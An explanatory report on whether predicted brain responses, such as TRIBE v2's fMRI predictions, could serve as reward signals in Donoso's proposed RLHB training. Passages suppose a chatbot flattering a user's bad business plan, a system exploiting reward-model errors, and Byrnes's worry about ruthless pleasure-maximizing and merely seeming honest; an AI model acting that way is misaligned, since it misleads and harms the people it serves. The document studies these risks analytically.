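# Predicted brain responses as a signal for teaching AI systems human values

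## How brain responses are measured and predicted, and what a reward signal needs

A predicted brain response is a model's estimate of the activity that a video, a sound or a text would produce in a human brain. Researchers fit the model to brain recordings from people who watched, listened or read. The model can then estimate the response to any new stimulus without a scanner. Developers train AI systems partly on human judgments of the systems' outputs, but those judgments are slow to collect and contain only what people are able and willing to report. Predicted brain responses might supplement or replace these judgments. Whether they can do so depends on three separate questions: how accurately the model predicts the brain response, whether that response tracks what people prefer, and whether people would endorse the preference on reflection.

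### What fMRI and EEG record

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures blood oxygen, an indirect sign of brain activity. When nerve cells in a region become active, the blood supply rises by more than the tissue needs. Koc, Rakowski and colleagues (2026) report in *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations of Task-Based and Resting-State Functional Magnetic Resonance* that blood flow rises by 30–50% but oxygen consumption by only 10–15%. The surplus of oxygen-rich blood brightens the image, typically by 0.6–0.8% of the baseline. The brightening peaks 4–6 seconds after the neural activity and takes 12–20 seconds to fade, so the responses to successive moments of a film overlap. Oota, Chen and colleagues (2024) note in *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment* that each image of the whole brain also takes one to four seconds to acquire. Although its timing is coarse,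 fMRI shows fairly precisely where the activity is.

Many other things can change the signal by 1%. Small head movements produce large false changes. Breathing alters the carbon dioxide in the blood, which widens vessels across the whole brain, and each heartbeat makes the arteries pulse and shifts the tissue around them. Software removes part of this noise. Air in the sinuses also distorts the magnetic field nearby, and Koc and colleagues list the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, among the places where the signal can vanish. This makes value harder to study, because the orbitofrontal cortex overlaps with the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC). The vmPFC and the ventral striatum (which includes the nucleus accumbens) are the brain's main valuation regions, meaning regions whose activity varies with reward or subjective value.

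Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages from electrodes on the scalp. These voltages come from slow currents at the synapses of nerve cells that are active in synchrony across roughly ten square centimetres of cortex, according to the review *Neural Correlates of Burnout Syndrome Based on Electroencephalography (EEG)*. EEG can time brain activity to within a few milliseconds, but it locates that activity poorly, because the skull and scalp blur the voltages over centimetres and many different arrangements of sources inside the head would give the same readings. It barely detects activity in deep structures, so it is largely unable to measure the ventral striatum.

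Eyes and muscles generate voltages too. A blink causes a large, brief deflection in the EEG, and the jaw, face, heart, nearby power lines and loose electrodes also contaminate the signal. *A Systematic Review of Techniques for Artifact Detection and Artifact Category Identification* (Arpaia, De Luca and colleagues, 2025) covers 58 studies of wearable EEG, which people could use outside a laboratory. Wearable sets usually have fewer than sixteen electrodes, often without conductive gel, which makes the standard methods for separating brain signals from the rest less effective. Some of the contamination also varies with the stimulus. For example, people smile at a funny video, so a system that seems to detect amusement from brain activity may be detecting cheek muscle activity instead.

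An event-related potential (ERP) is a voltage change in the EEG that follows an event at a characteristic delay. *Brain responses vary in duration* describes the classic experiment, in which people watch for a rare target among frequent distractors, and the averaged traces for the two kinds of stimulus diverge about 350 milliseconds after the stimulus appears. Averaging is essential because ERPs are only 1–20 microvolts, and researchers usually combine hundreds of trials to find one. Averaging divides random noise by the square root of the number of trials. If a 5-microvolt ERP sits in 20 microvolts of noise, a single trial shows almost nothing, but averaging 100 trials reduces the noise to 2 microvolts. A person normally reads an AI system's answer once, which provides only a single trial.

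### Encoding models and decoding models

An encoding model takes a stimulus and predicts the brain response to it. A decoding model takes a recorded brain response and infers the stimulus, the mental state or the preference behind it. A decoding model therefore needs a new recording from a scanner or electrodes each time it is used, while a fitted encoding model needs only the stimulus.

Most fMRI encoding models are built by following the same basic steps. *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework* (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025) teaches these steps in a set of tutorials, and *LITcoder* (Binhuraib, Gao and Ivanova, 2025) presents a software library built around them.

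1. Scan people while they watch films or listen to stories, and set some of the recordings aside for the test.
2. Run the same films or stories through a pretrained neural network, such as a language model, and keep the network's internal activations as features. Speech yields three or four tokens (words or pieces of words) a second and the scanner delivers an image every two seconds or so, so average the activations within each interval.
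3. Make several copies of the features, each with a different delay, to allow for the slow blood flow. With delays of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds, the prediction for second 30 of a film draws on the features at seconds 22, 24, 26, 28 and 30. *Human and Machine Annotations Predict Brain Responses to Naturalistic Movies Across Development* (2026) uses delays of 3.2, 4.8 and 6.4 seconds.
4. Fit a regression for each voxel, the small cube that is the unit of an fMRI image; a typical data set has about 100,000 of them. The usual choice is ridge regression, which picks the weights *w* that minimize ‖*y* − *Xw*‖² + λ‖*w*‖², where *y* is the recorded signal and *X* holds the delayed features. The second term penalizes large weights, so that thousands of features do not simply fit the noise.
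5. Predict the recordings from step 1 that the regression never used, and compute the correlation between the predicted and the recorded signal. A score of 1 would be perfect and 0 means no linear relation.

Prediction scores depend a good deal on how researchers choose the test recordings. Binhuraib and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they shuffled the moments of a story before dividing them into training and test sets than when they held out whole stretches of time. Neighbouring moments of a story resemble each other, and so do neighbouring brain images. After shuffling, the regression had been trained on moments right next to the test moments, which raised its scores. The researchers also found, in all three of their data sets, that the models predicted brain responses less accurately for people who moved their heads more.

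*TRIBE* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2025) replaced the regression with a larger neural network that takes video, sound and transcript as input. The model, the forerunner of TRIBE v2, won a 2025 competition against more than 260 teams. It was trained on over 80 hours of fMRI per person, mostly recorded during the television series *Friends*. The average correlation was 0.32 on a new season of *Friends*, but fell to 0.21 on films of other kinds and 0.17 on a silent Charlie Chaplin film. The model's 1,000 target areas are all in the cortex, so it does not predict responses in the ventral striatum.

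### The noise ceiling

A correlation of 0.32 sounds poor, but no model could reach 1. The same person's brain responds a little differently each time to the same clip, the scanner adds noise of its own, and a model that sees only the clip cannot predict either. The noise ceiling is the highest score a perfect model could reach, given how noisy the recordings are. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, write it, for the average of *n* recordings of the same stimulus, as

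ceiling = √( S / (S + N/*n*) )

where *S* is the variance that the stimulus causes and *N* is the variance of the noise in one recording.

Suppose that *S* is 1 and *N* is 4. The ceiling is √(1/5), or 0.45, for a single recording. It rises to √(1/2), or 0.71, for the average of four recordings and to 0.85 for the average of ten. A model that correlates at 0.35 with the four-recording average has therefore reached about half of the highest possible correlation. Squaring the correlations gives shares of variance, so the same model accounts for 0.12 of the variance out of a possible 0.50, or about a quarter.

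Both conventions are in use, and they are easy to confuse. *Future Video Generation Better Aligns with the Human Visual Cortex* (2026) defines the ceiling as a share of variance, without the square root. D'Ascoli and colleagues divided their correlations by a ceiling estimated from two films their participants had seen twice. They described the result, 0.54, as 54% of explainable variance, but it is a ratio of correlations, and the share of explainable variance is nearer 29%. Maier and colleagues show that the common estimators can underestimate the ceiling, for instance when the response to a stimulus differs between the people or sessions that the estimator treats as repeats. A ceiling that is too low makes a model look better than it is.

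The formula counts any change in a viewer's response to the same clip as noise (*N*), including changes that occur because she is tired or has changed her mind about the subject. An encoding model can't predict these changes, because it gives the same prediction each time it receives the same clip. Averaging over many people raises the noise ceiling further, but the model is then predicting the group-average response, and most of what is particular to each person is lost. A model can therefore come close to its noise ceiling and still miss the differences within and between people that a system meant to serve individuals would need.

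### Reward signals and evaluation signals

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to train AI systems using human judgments. People choose which of two outputs they prefer, over many pairs. Developers then fit a reward model, a network that gives each output a score *r*, so that the scores reproduce those choices. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer output A to output B is 1/(1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))), so an output that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred. The AI system then produces new outputs, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the system to score higher. Donoso (2026) argues in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* that ratings capture only part of how people value things, and that brain data could supply some of what is missing.

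A score derived from the brain could serve in this process as an evaluation signal, which only measures the system, or as a reward signal, which changes it. The score has to be considerably better to serve as a reward signal.

Suppose that a score equals an output's true quality plus an error, and that the two are independent, normally distributed and equally spread out. Comparing two chatbots by their average scores over a thousand answers each is fairly reliable, because the errors mostly cancel. But picking the highest-scoring answers also favors answers with positive errors, and stricter selection brings larger errors on average. If an answer scores four points above average, we should expect two of those points to come from better quality and two from error.

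Training is worse than selection in this respect. An encoding model makes the same error every time it is given the same input. If it overstates the response to fast cutting or emotional words, training can push the system to produce more of them. The score then rises while what it was meant to measure stops improving or declines, which is known as over-optimization. Good test scores do little to rule this out, because encoding models are tested on ordinary films and stories, and training can lead the system to produce material unlike those. The drop from *Friends* to Charlie Chaplin shows how much accuracy can fall with a change of genre alone, even when the film was not made to raise the model's output.

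### From brain activity to reward

Even a perfect encoding model would predict only activity in a region. To treat that activity as a sign of reward is a reverse inference, the step from activity in a brain region to the conclusion that a particular mental process took place. Bayes' rule gives the strength of the step:

P(reward | active) = P(active | reward) × P(reward) / P(active)

If a hypothetical region is active in 80% of rewarding moments and 40% of all others, and 30% of moments are rewarding, then out of 100 moments it is active in 24 of the 30 rewarding ones and 28 of the other 70. When the region is active, the probability that the moment is rewarding is therefore 24/52, or 0.46, so the moment is more likely to be unrewarding. This probability also depends on how common rewarding moments are. If only 10% of moments are rewarding and the region's response rates stay the same, it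 falls to 0.18.

In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), Poldrack measured the problem for the well-known belief that activity in Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, means a person is processing language. In a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons, the area was active in 19% of those that involved language and 8% of the rest. Someone who initially gave language processing a probability of 0.50 should therefore raise it to 0.69 on learning that the area was active. The odds rise by a factor of 2.3, compared with 2 for the invented region above. Statisticians conventionally call any factor under 3 weak evidence.

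Researchers already often used such arguments to infer reward. One of Poldrack's examples is a study of an economic game in which players could punish cheats. The striatum was active when they did, and the researchers inferred that punishing was rewarding. In a study of rats, the striatum was more active while they suckled pups than after cocaine, and the researchers concluded that suckling was more rewarding. Poldrack did not reject such inferences outright, but he advised using smaller regions, which tend to be more selective, and seeking supporting evidence from behaviour. In his data, a 4-millimetre cube raised the odds by a factor of 4.5, and a 40-millimetre cube by a factor of 1.7. A developer could go further by fitting a decoding model directly to people's choices and counting how often it is right about new people. This would replace an assumption with a measured error rate, although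 the rate would hold only for situations like those in the test.

### The chain from stimulus to endorsed value

Any plan to train or judge AI systems by predicted brain responses relies on a chain:

stimulus → predicted response → actual response → momentary preference → endorsed value

Suppose a chatbot is rewarded when its answers raise the predicted activity of a valuation region, and it praises a user's bad business plan. The encoding model's features may capture the answer's warm tone but not the fact that the praise is false, so the prediction is based on the wrong properties of the stimulus. The prediction may also be right for the average volunteer in the scanner but wrong for this user, who distrusts compliments. Her valuation region may respond because she is surprised, even though she dislikes the answer. Or she may like the answer, invest her savings, and wish a year later that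 the chatbot had been blunt. In that last case, the encoding model was accurate and the region did signal preference, but the reward was still a mistake because her preference lacked endorsement, meaning that she did not approve of it on reflection.

Success at one link is thus no evidence about the next, and modest losses compound quickly. If each quantity depends only on the one before it, and the relations are linear, the correlations along the chain multiply. For example, if the predicted response correlated with the actual response at 0.5, the actual response with momentary preference at 0.4, and momentary preference with endorsed value at 0.7, the predicted response would correlate with endorsed value at 0.14.

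The real figure could be higher, since a predicted response can also correlate with preference through the features used to predict it, independently of the brain. Those features come from a pretrained network, and a reward model could use them to predict people's ratings without any brain data. A predicted brain response that matches people's preferences should therefore be compared with an ordinary reward model fitted to the same features.

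## The proposal to add brain signals to training from human feedback

In January 2026, Donoso proposed adding a second score to RLHF. A reward model would still score an AI system's answer, and the second score would be derived from activity in the brain's valuation regions as people read the answer. He calls the method reinforcement learning from human brain, or RLHB. His paper is theoretical and contains no experiment, and he writes that demonstrating a specific algorithm would take a different kind of research. In a companion article from April, *Human brain data* (2026), Donoso says that developers of large general-purpose models do not yet train them on brain data.

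### What ratings leave out

Donoso writes B(t) for a person's brain activity over time and A(t) for her observable actions, such as speaking, writing or rating an answer. Since voluntary actions originate in the brain, he treats A as a partial projection of B. Scanners and electrodes record B imperfectly, and he calls this record B*(t). He hypothesizes that B* contains some of the information about B that is missing from A. For example, a rater's click on the better of two answers does not show how strongly she preferred it, whether she hesitated, or whether something in the other answer appealed to her.

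Few people would dispute that the brain holds more than a click conveys. The open question is whether present-day recordings capture the missing part well enough to use. Donoso names several signals that might carry it:

| Signal | Where he would look | What he would do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and value | Ventral striatum, vmPFC, orbitofrontal cortex | Add it to the reward |
| Confidence | vmPFC | Give confident ratings more weight |
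| Novelty and salience | Ventral striatum, amygdala | Choose which outputs people should evaluate |
| Effort and self-control | Several regions, including the ventral striatum | Detect difficult or ambiguous evaluations |
| Negative affect | Insula, amygdala | Penalize the output |

The same regions appear in several rows. Donoso himself says that the ventral striatum responds to expected reward, to novelty, to effort and to the confirmation of a new rule during reasoning. He acknowledges the problem of reverse inference and suggests recording all the valuation regions at once, so that researchers can control for novelty, effort and the other factors. That would help to the extent that researchers can distinguish the signals in the recordings.

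He also sees an advantage in some valuation being automatic and unintentional, which gives the data "a degree of objectivity and immediacy". But this means a rater can't reconsider her response before giving it, as she can with a click.

### The objective

Donoso gives one equation for what training would maximize:

J(θ) = E[ *r*_φ(*x*, *y*) + α·*B*_valuation(*x*, *y*) − β·log( π_θ(*y*|*x*) / π_ref(*y*|*x*) ) ]

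*x* is a prompt from a data set *D*, and *y* is the AI system's answer. The system, π_θ, assigns a probability to every possible answer, and training adjusts its parameters θ. E is the average over prompts and answers. The reward model *r*_φ has parameters φ and works as it does in RLHF. *B*_valuation is a single number derived from a valuation-related brain signal for that prompt and answer, and α sets its weight. The equation describes ordinary RLHF when α is zero.

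The last term is a penalty for differing from π_ref, a reference model that is usually a frozen copy of the system from before this stage of training. The penalty keeps the system from moving away from ordinary language to get a high score. If the system has become four times as likely as the reference to give some answer, the logarithm of that ratio is 1.39, and with β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.14. The average of this logarithm over the system's answers is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

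Donoso allows *B*_valuation to be measured directly or predicted by a model trained on brain recordings. In practice, almost all the values would have to be predicted, because the system produces new answers during training that nobody has read. If it produced a million answers and each took 30 seconds to read, measuring one person's response to all of them would take over 8,000 hours in a scanner. RLHF needs a reward model for the same reason, since people can't rate every answer. RLHB would therefore train against two fitted models, and the system could learn to exploit the errors of both.

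Donoso points to TRIBE v2 as a possible predictor for early experiments. He cautions that existing models' training data may not cover the signals relevant to valuation, and the original TRIBE left out the ventral striatum.

*B*_valuation also depends only on the prompt and the answer, so it is the same for every reader. Donoso regards this as a strength, because training can use group-level statistics, which tolerate more noise than a device that must work for one user. It is uncertain how well one predictor can work for everyone. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2026) used near-infrared light, which tracks blood oxygen near the surface of the brain, to estimate how well an AI agent was performing. Adjusting their models with a small sample of a person's own data raised the average F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy,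 by 17% when the models sorted performance into two classes and by 41% when they used more.

### How much the brain signal should count

Suppose a patient asks a chatbot whether to pay for a second scan. Answer A explains plainly that the scan would add little. Answer B tells the gripping story of someone whose life a second scan saved. The reward model scores A at 1.0 and B at 0.6, while the brain signal is 0.2 for A and 0.9 for B. If the drift penalty is the same for both answers, it can be left out of the comparison, so A's total is 1.0 + 0.2α and B's is 0.6 + 0.9α. B scores higher when 0.7α exceeds 0.4, which happens once α is above about 0.57.

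| α | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| 0.57 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.50 |

Under the usual RLHF formula, a lead of 0.4 means about 60% of raters would pick A. With α at 1, B leads by 0.3, and training treats the pair as if 57% of raters had picked B.

The effect on the system's behaviour can be much larger than these percentages. The policy that maximizes the objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(*y*|*x*)·e^(score/β), where the score is *r* + α*B*. If the reference model is equally likely to give A or B and β is 0.1, the fully trained system gives A about 55 times as often as B when α is 0, and B about 20 times as often as A when α is 1.

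Researchers cannot use brain recordings to determine what α should be, because how much weight to give the brain signal relative to stated preferences is a value judgment. The signal and the ratings have no natural common unit, and Donoso assumes that researchers will normalize the signal suitably. If they double its scale, the threshold for α falls to 0.29.

A developer could try to avoid the judgment by choosing the α that best predicts raters' choices on new pairs. Ratings would then remain the standard, and the brain signal would only help estimate them. To justify overruling the ratings, the developer needs another standard, such as what the same people think of the two answers a month later. In this example, any α above 0.57 reverses the raters' choice, even though Donoso describes brain data as a complement to human feedback, not a replacement.

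### Uses that assume less

Several of the other uses Donoso lists could work even if brain activity does not measure value. For instance, he suggests that novelty or salience signals could help determine which outputs people evaluate. If the signal is misleading, raters spend time on the wrong outputs, but the training still follows their judgments.

Weighting ratings by confidence gives the brain more influence. Suppose two raters pick B with a confidence of 0.3 each, and one picks A with a confidence of 0.9. A gets 60% of the total weight although most raters preferred B, so a wrong confidence signal can overturn a majority. If everyone picked A, weighting can't make B win, but a directly added reward can. The signal also needs checking because the vmPFC responds to value as well as confidence. A rater who likes both answers might therefore look sure of her choice. Asking raters how sure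 they are would be cheaper than using brain signals.

The least demanding use is to train the reward model to predict brain signals alongside ratings, which Donoso hopes would make it more robust. One way to do this is to give the network two outputs and minimize

loss = error on ratings + λ × error on brain signals

and then discard the brain output before using the model to train the AI system. The brain data influence only the features that the network learns. Nobody has to decide whether a response means pleasure, surprise or effort, because there is a direct test: compare the network with one trained on ratings alone, and see which better predicts the ratings of new people on new kinds of answers. If the brain data contain nothing useful, the comparison should show no gain.

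Donoso cites *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that brain signals can help align AI outputs. The experiment used EEG to decide when to revise an image but left the AI models' parameters unchanged. It is therefore relevant to reading satisfaction from the brain, but it does not test RLHB as a training method.

### When brain data would be worth collecting

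Donoso takes his criterion from *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a survey of ways neuroscience might make AI safer. The criterion is that brain data are worth collecting if they cost less than behavioural data for the same information, or if they contain information that behaviour cannot reveal.

To judge the cost, Mineault and colleagues compared how much information different brain recordings yield. Their benchmark is 10 bits per second, an estimated upper limit for many overt behaviours, though speech carries about 39. In the studies they collected, fMRI reached 6.95 bits per second for decoding text, EEG reached 1.31 for spelling, and near-infrared light reached 0.078. One EEG system reached 16.86, but it relied on the brain's response to flickering targets, which is less relevant to training AI systems. They judged fMRI too expensive to scale up and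 saw more promise in functional ultrasound and electrodes placed in or on the brain.

At 6.95 bits per second, fMRI conveys information some 200 times faster than a person who takes 30 seconds to choose between two answers, since that choice conveys at most one bit. But the fMRI bits identify words, and a developer already knows which words the chatbot wrote. Only information about how the reader values them would be new. Suppose a person is equally likely to prefer either of two answers, and a decoding model guesses her preference correctly 80% of the time. Each guess then yields about 0.28 bits, compared with a full bit from her click.

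Donoso argues that recordings should be judged by the extra cost of adding them to a rating session that would happen anyway, and that EEG would add little to that session's cost. But the developer has already paid for the ratings, so the recordings have to supply something the ratings lack to justify the added expense. The cost condition could be easier to meet if people were already wearing recording devices for other reasons, such as games, and reacted to many outputs without stopping to rate them. Donoso expects such devices to spread.

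EEG is also poorly suited to recording the ventral striatum. Donoso hopes that models will learn to predict fMRI activity from EEG, which would add another prediction to the chain.

Behaviour may reveal the information if researchers try hard enough to elicit it. The case for brain data is clearest for people who cannot speak or press a button, and Zhang and colleagues had such users in mind. Mineault and colleagues also list moral judgments, complex emotions, skills that people cannot explain, and mental states that may not match behaviour, such as trust or malice. For many of these, richer behavioural data may be enough. The survey describes experiments in which researchers improved image-recognition models by asking people which pictures were most alike or having them click on the important parts of a picture. Raters could likewise use a sliding scale, explain their choice, or answer the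 same question again a week later.

The remaining information is what people conceal or do not notice, and a model that decodes it from brain signals is hard to check. Researchers usually train such a model on what people report, so it learns to reproduce their reports. They could train it where people have little reason to lie, such as under anonymity, and apply it where people have more reason to, but they would have to assume that the brain signal means the same thing in both settings. They could also test the signal against a later outcome, such as whether the person regrets following the advice. Regret eventually shows in behaviour too, so the brain signal would be useful there because it comes earlier.

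When they wrote, Mineault and colleagues knew of no clear demonstration that training on brain data had improved a model in a way directly relevant to AI safety. They recommended recording a few people for at least ten hours each, and ideally hundreds of hours, because the data are so noisy. Donoso's plan puts more weight on covering many people. It starts with existing prediction models and then moves to simple EEG recordings of a reasonable number of raters, which should reduce the risk of fitting the quirks of a few brains.

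### Byrnes's search for the reward function itself

Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, also looks to the brain for a reward, but he wants to find the innate rules that generate the brain's rewards rather than record how it responds to content. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains how he divides the brain into two parts. A learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and the striatum, builds a model of the world from experience. A steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is largely innate and supplies the rewards that train the learning subsystem.

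Both main valuation regions are in the learning subsystem. If Byrnes is right, Donoso's signal largely reflects what a particular person has learned to expect and like, while much of the brain's system for guiding that learning is in other regions.

Young songbirds illustrate the difference between recording reward responses and knowing the rule behind them. They learn to sing by imitating an older bird, and their dopamine neurons respond according to how closely each note matches the remembered song. Recordings of those responses alone would show which notes one bird found rewarding, but someone who discovered the rule, "match your tutor", could also predict the responses of a bird raised by a different tutor. The rule also has exceptions, such as when the bird sings to a mate and the same circuits suppress the error signals.

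Human social rewards are harder to explain, because an innate circuit cannot contain a concept such as "colleague". Byrnes proposes that circuits he calls Thought Assessors learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. These predictions connect learned concepts to innate reactions, so the thought of a colleague's contempt can trigger shame.

Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, considers building versions of two human social drives into a future AI system. "Sympathy Reward" rewards a person for thinking that a friend is happy. "Approval Reward" rewards a person for thinking that others regard them well, and Byrnes says it grows into pride in being honest or helpful. He would leave out the drives to enjoy an enemy's suffering and to pick fights.

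Two of his worries also apply to RLHB. He expects that a powerful system with Sympathy Reward alone would maximize pleasure ruthlessly, for example by keeping everyone on heroin drips. A system trained to raise valuation activity has a similar incentive, countered only by the ratings and the drift penalty. He also thinks that seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest, because people react immediately to how someone comes across. The brain signal in RLHB is also an immediate reaction.

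Byrnes's own programme is a long way from use. Asterisk's essay notes that his hypotheses are not fully worked out, either biologically or as algorithms, and that testing them could require years of brain-mapping megaprojects. He is also planning for a hypothetical AI system that learns much as the brain does, and he doubts that today's language models will lead to general intelligence. Developers could try RLHB on a current language model with an existing encoding model, but nobody yet knows how to write the reward function Byrnes is looking for.

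## TRIBE v2, a model that predicts brain responses to video, sound and text

Donoso suggests using TRIBE v2, an encoding model that Meta released in March 2026, for early experiments with RLHB. It takes video, sound, text or any combination of them and predicts the fMRI signal across the cortex for every second. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) describes the model as "a digital twin of human neural activity". By contrast, *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), a review of brain simulations, treats such models as a complement to simulations that try to explain how receptors, local circuits and the wiring between regions produce brain activity, because the models predict that activity without explaining it.

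### The Algonauts contest

The first TRIBE won the 2025 Algonauts contest, in which teams received recordings of four people's brain responses to videos and had to predict the same people's responses to other videos. The final ranking depended on films unlike the *Friends* episodes used for most of the recordings. The first TRIBE, a weighted average of 1,000 separately trained models, scored 0.215 on these films, and the runner-up scored 0.210. This margin, which d'Ascoli and colleagues call substantial, is small compared with the variation in TRIBE's scores across the four people, which ranged from 0.17 to 0.24.

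The researchers also removed parts of the model to see what each contributed. The model scored 0.22 on held-out recordings with text alone, 0.24 with sound alone, 0.25 with video alone and 0.31 with all three. Removing the transformer, which combines information over time, lowered the score to 0.23. Training a separate model for each viewer lowered it only from 0.31 to 0.29.

### From a film to a predicted scan

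The second version keeps this design and predicts the cortex in much finer detail. D'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026), in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, describe how it works:

1. Three pretrained networks process the stimulus. Llama 3.2, a language model, takes each word of the transcript together with the 1,024 words before it. Wav2Vec-BERT takes the sound in 60-second pieces. V-JEPA 2, a video model, takes 64 frames from the preceding four seconds. All three stay frozen, meaning that training on brain data never changes them.
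2. The software keeps activations from several depths of each network, at two time points per second. It compresses them to 384 numbers per network, so 1,152 numbers describe each half second of the film.
3. A transformer with eight layers takes 100 seconds of these numbers at a time. It can relate a line of dialogue to something that appeared on screen a minute earlier. It produces one set of numbers per second.
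4. A final linear layer turns each set into 20,484 values, one for each point on a standard map of the cortex. The points are about 4 millimetres apart. Every training participant has a separate version of this layer.

The researchers shifted the recordings by five seconds to allow for the delay in blood flow, and trained the model to minimize the squared difference between predicted and recorded signals. During training they hid each of the three inputs 30% of the time, which prepares the model for silent films and podcasts. In 10% of cases they also replaced the participant's own final layer with a shared one. The shared layer, which the released model uses by default, predicts responses for people outside the training data and in effect estimates the group average.

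Two details of the inputs affect how a developer could use the model. First, the researchers average V-JEPA 2's activations over the whole frame to save memory, which discards most of the information about where things are on the screen. Second, according to the model card, Meta's *TRIBE v2*, the software converts written text to speech and then transcribes the speech to get the timing of each word. For a chatbot's written answer, the model would therefore predict the response of someone hearing a synthetic voice read it aloud. The raters in Donoso's proposal would instead read the answer at their own speed and could reread sentences.

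### Training on 25 people, testing on 695

The training data for TRIBE v2 are 451.6 hours of fMRI from 25 people. The TRIBE v2 paper covers 1,117.7 hours from 720 people, but the other 695 people served to test the model. *Boosting Brain-to-Image Decoding with TRIBE v2 Data Augmentation*, a follow-up by Meta's own researchers (Benchetrit, Careil and colleagues, 2026), incorrectly describes the model as pretrained on more than 1,000 hours.

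| Data set | Use | People | Hours of fMRI | Material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtois NeuroMod | Training | 4 | 268.7 | *Friends* and four films |
| LeBel | Training | 8 | 85.8 | Podcast stories |
| BOLD Moments | Training | 10 | 61.9 | Three-second video clips |
| Wen | Training | 3 | 35.2 | Short silent videos |
| Narratives | Testing | 321 | 146.6 | Spoken stories |
| Human Connectome Project | Testing | 176 | 178.7 | Film |
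| Le Petit Prince | Testing | 112 | 180.2 | A spoken story |
| Naturalistic Neuroimaging Database | Testing | 86 | 160.6 | Full-length films |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 167 people for the Human Connectome Project.)

The researchers split the data this way because earlier work had found that many hours from a few people train a better encoding model than a few hours from many, while a reliable group average requires many people. But as a result, four people supplied 59% of the training hours, mostly by watching one American sitcom. The model's predictions for an "average" person are extrapolated from 25 people's brains, and the researchers then checked them against hundreds of others.

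### How accurate the predictions are

To test the model on new people, d'Ascoli and colleagues correlated its prediction with the average response of everyone in a test data set. They also correlated each person's scan with the average of the others. In all four data sets, the model's prediction matched the average better than most individual scans did. The difference was largest in the Human Connectome Project data, where the model's correlation was near 0.4, about twice that of the median individual.

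These recordings suit the test unusually well because they come from a 7-tesla scanner, which gives a cleaner signal than the 3-tesla machines used for the other data sets, and because each person watched about an hour of the same material. The best-known figure for TRIBE v2 therefore depends on one hour of film. Squaring 0.4 gives 0.16, so the model accounts for roughly a sixth of the variance in the group average. Averaging 176 people should remove most of the noise, so noise probably explains little of the remaining five-sixths.

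More data would probably help. On the Courtois recordings, accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of the training hours per person, with no sign of levelling off. Going from 10 to 20 hours therefore adds as much accuracy as going from 40 to 80, so each further gain of that size requires twice as much additional scanning as the last.

D'Ascoli and colleagues also repeated classic laboratory experiments on the model. They showed it pictures for one second every eight seconds, took the predicted activity five seconds after each picture, and subtracted the predicted response to the other categories of picture. The predictions for faces, places, bodies and written characters were highest in the regions that neuroscientists associate with each. In the language experiments, the model predicted more activity in the language areas for speech than for other sounds, and more in Broca's area for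 complex sentences than for simple ones. It also predicted more activity in the temporo-parietal junction and the middle temporal gyrus for sentences about emotional pain than for sentences about physical pain, as was found in the human volunteers. This was the closest any of the experiments came to testing feelings, and neither region is one of the main valuation regions.

Other basic properties of the brain are missing from TRIBE v2's predictions. When a pattern flickers on the left of a screen, the visual cortex on the right side of the brain responds, and vice versa. Strawa (2026), in *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model*, found almost no difference between the two sides in the model's predictions, as one would expect after averaging over the frame. He also played the model tones from 175 to 5,600 hertz. Different parts of the human auditory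 cortex respond most strongly to different pitches, but the model predicted nearly the same preference everywhere. Strawa had first confirmed that his method could recover both kinds of map from an artificial model that had them built in.

The model did much better with motion. Strawa compared its predicted responses to moving and static dots, and picked out the 1% of cortical points where movement raised the predicted response most. Of these, 22% lay in MT+, a motion area that takes up only 0.42% of the cortex. But the share fell to 10.7% when he removed the silent audio track from the video files, a change no viewer could have noticed. An AI system trained to raise the model's predictions might well exploit quirks of this kind.

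### Predicting the average and predicting a person

TRIBE v2 predicts the average brain response across people better than most individual scans do, but this doesn't show that it captures a person's own response better than a scanner does. An individual scan differs from the average because it contains both noise and features particular to that person's response. Those features lower the scan's score only because the target is the average.

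The variance of a scan can be divided into a shared response *S*, a personal response *D* and noise *N*. If these are independent, and the average of many people contains only the shared part, then

scan with group average = √( *S* / (*S* + *D* + *N*) )

scan with the person's own response = √( (*S* + *D*) / (*S* + *D* + *N*) )

If the model correlates with the shared part at 0.4 and has no information about the personal part, it correlates with the person's own response at 0.4 × √( *S* / (*S* + *D*) ). The table sets *S* to 1 and compares two imaginary populations that would both produce the published result, 0.2 for the median scan and 0.4 for the model.

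| Correlation | Everyone responds alike (*D* = 0, *N* = 24) | People differ a lot (*D* = 3, *N* = 21) |
|---|---|---|
| Scan with group average | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Model with group average | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Scan with own response | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Model with own response | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The model is twice as good as a scan at estimating a given person's response if everyone responds alike, but half as good if people differ a lot. The published comparison is consistent with both cases. People respond alike to a sudden loud noise but disagree about jokes, politics and advice, so the second column is probably closer to the conditions in which a value signal would be used.

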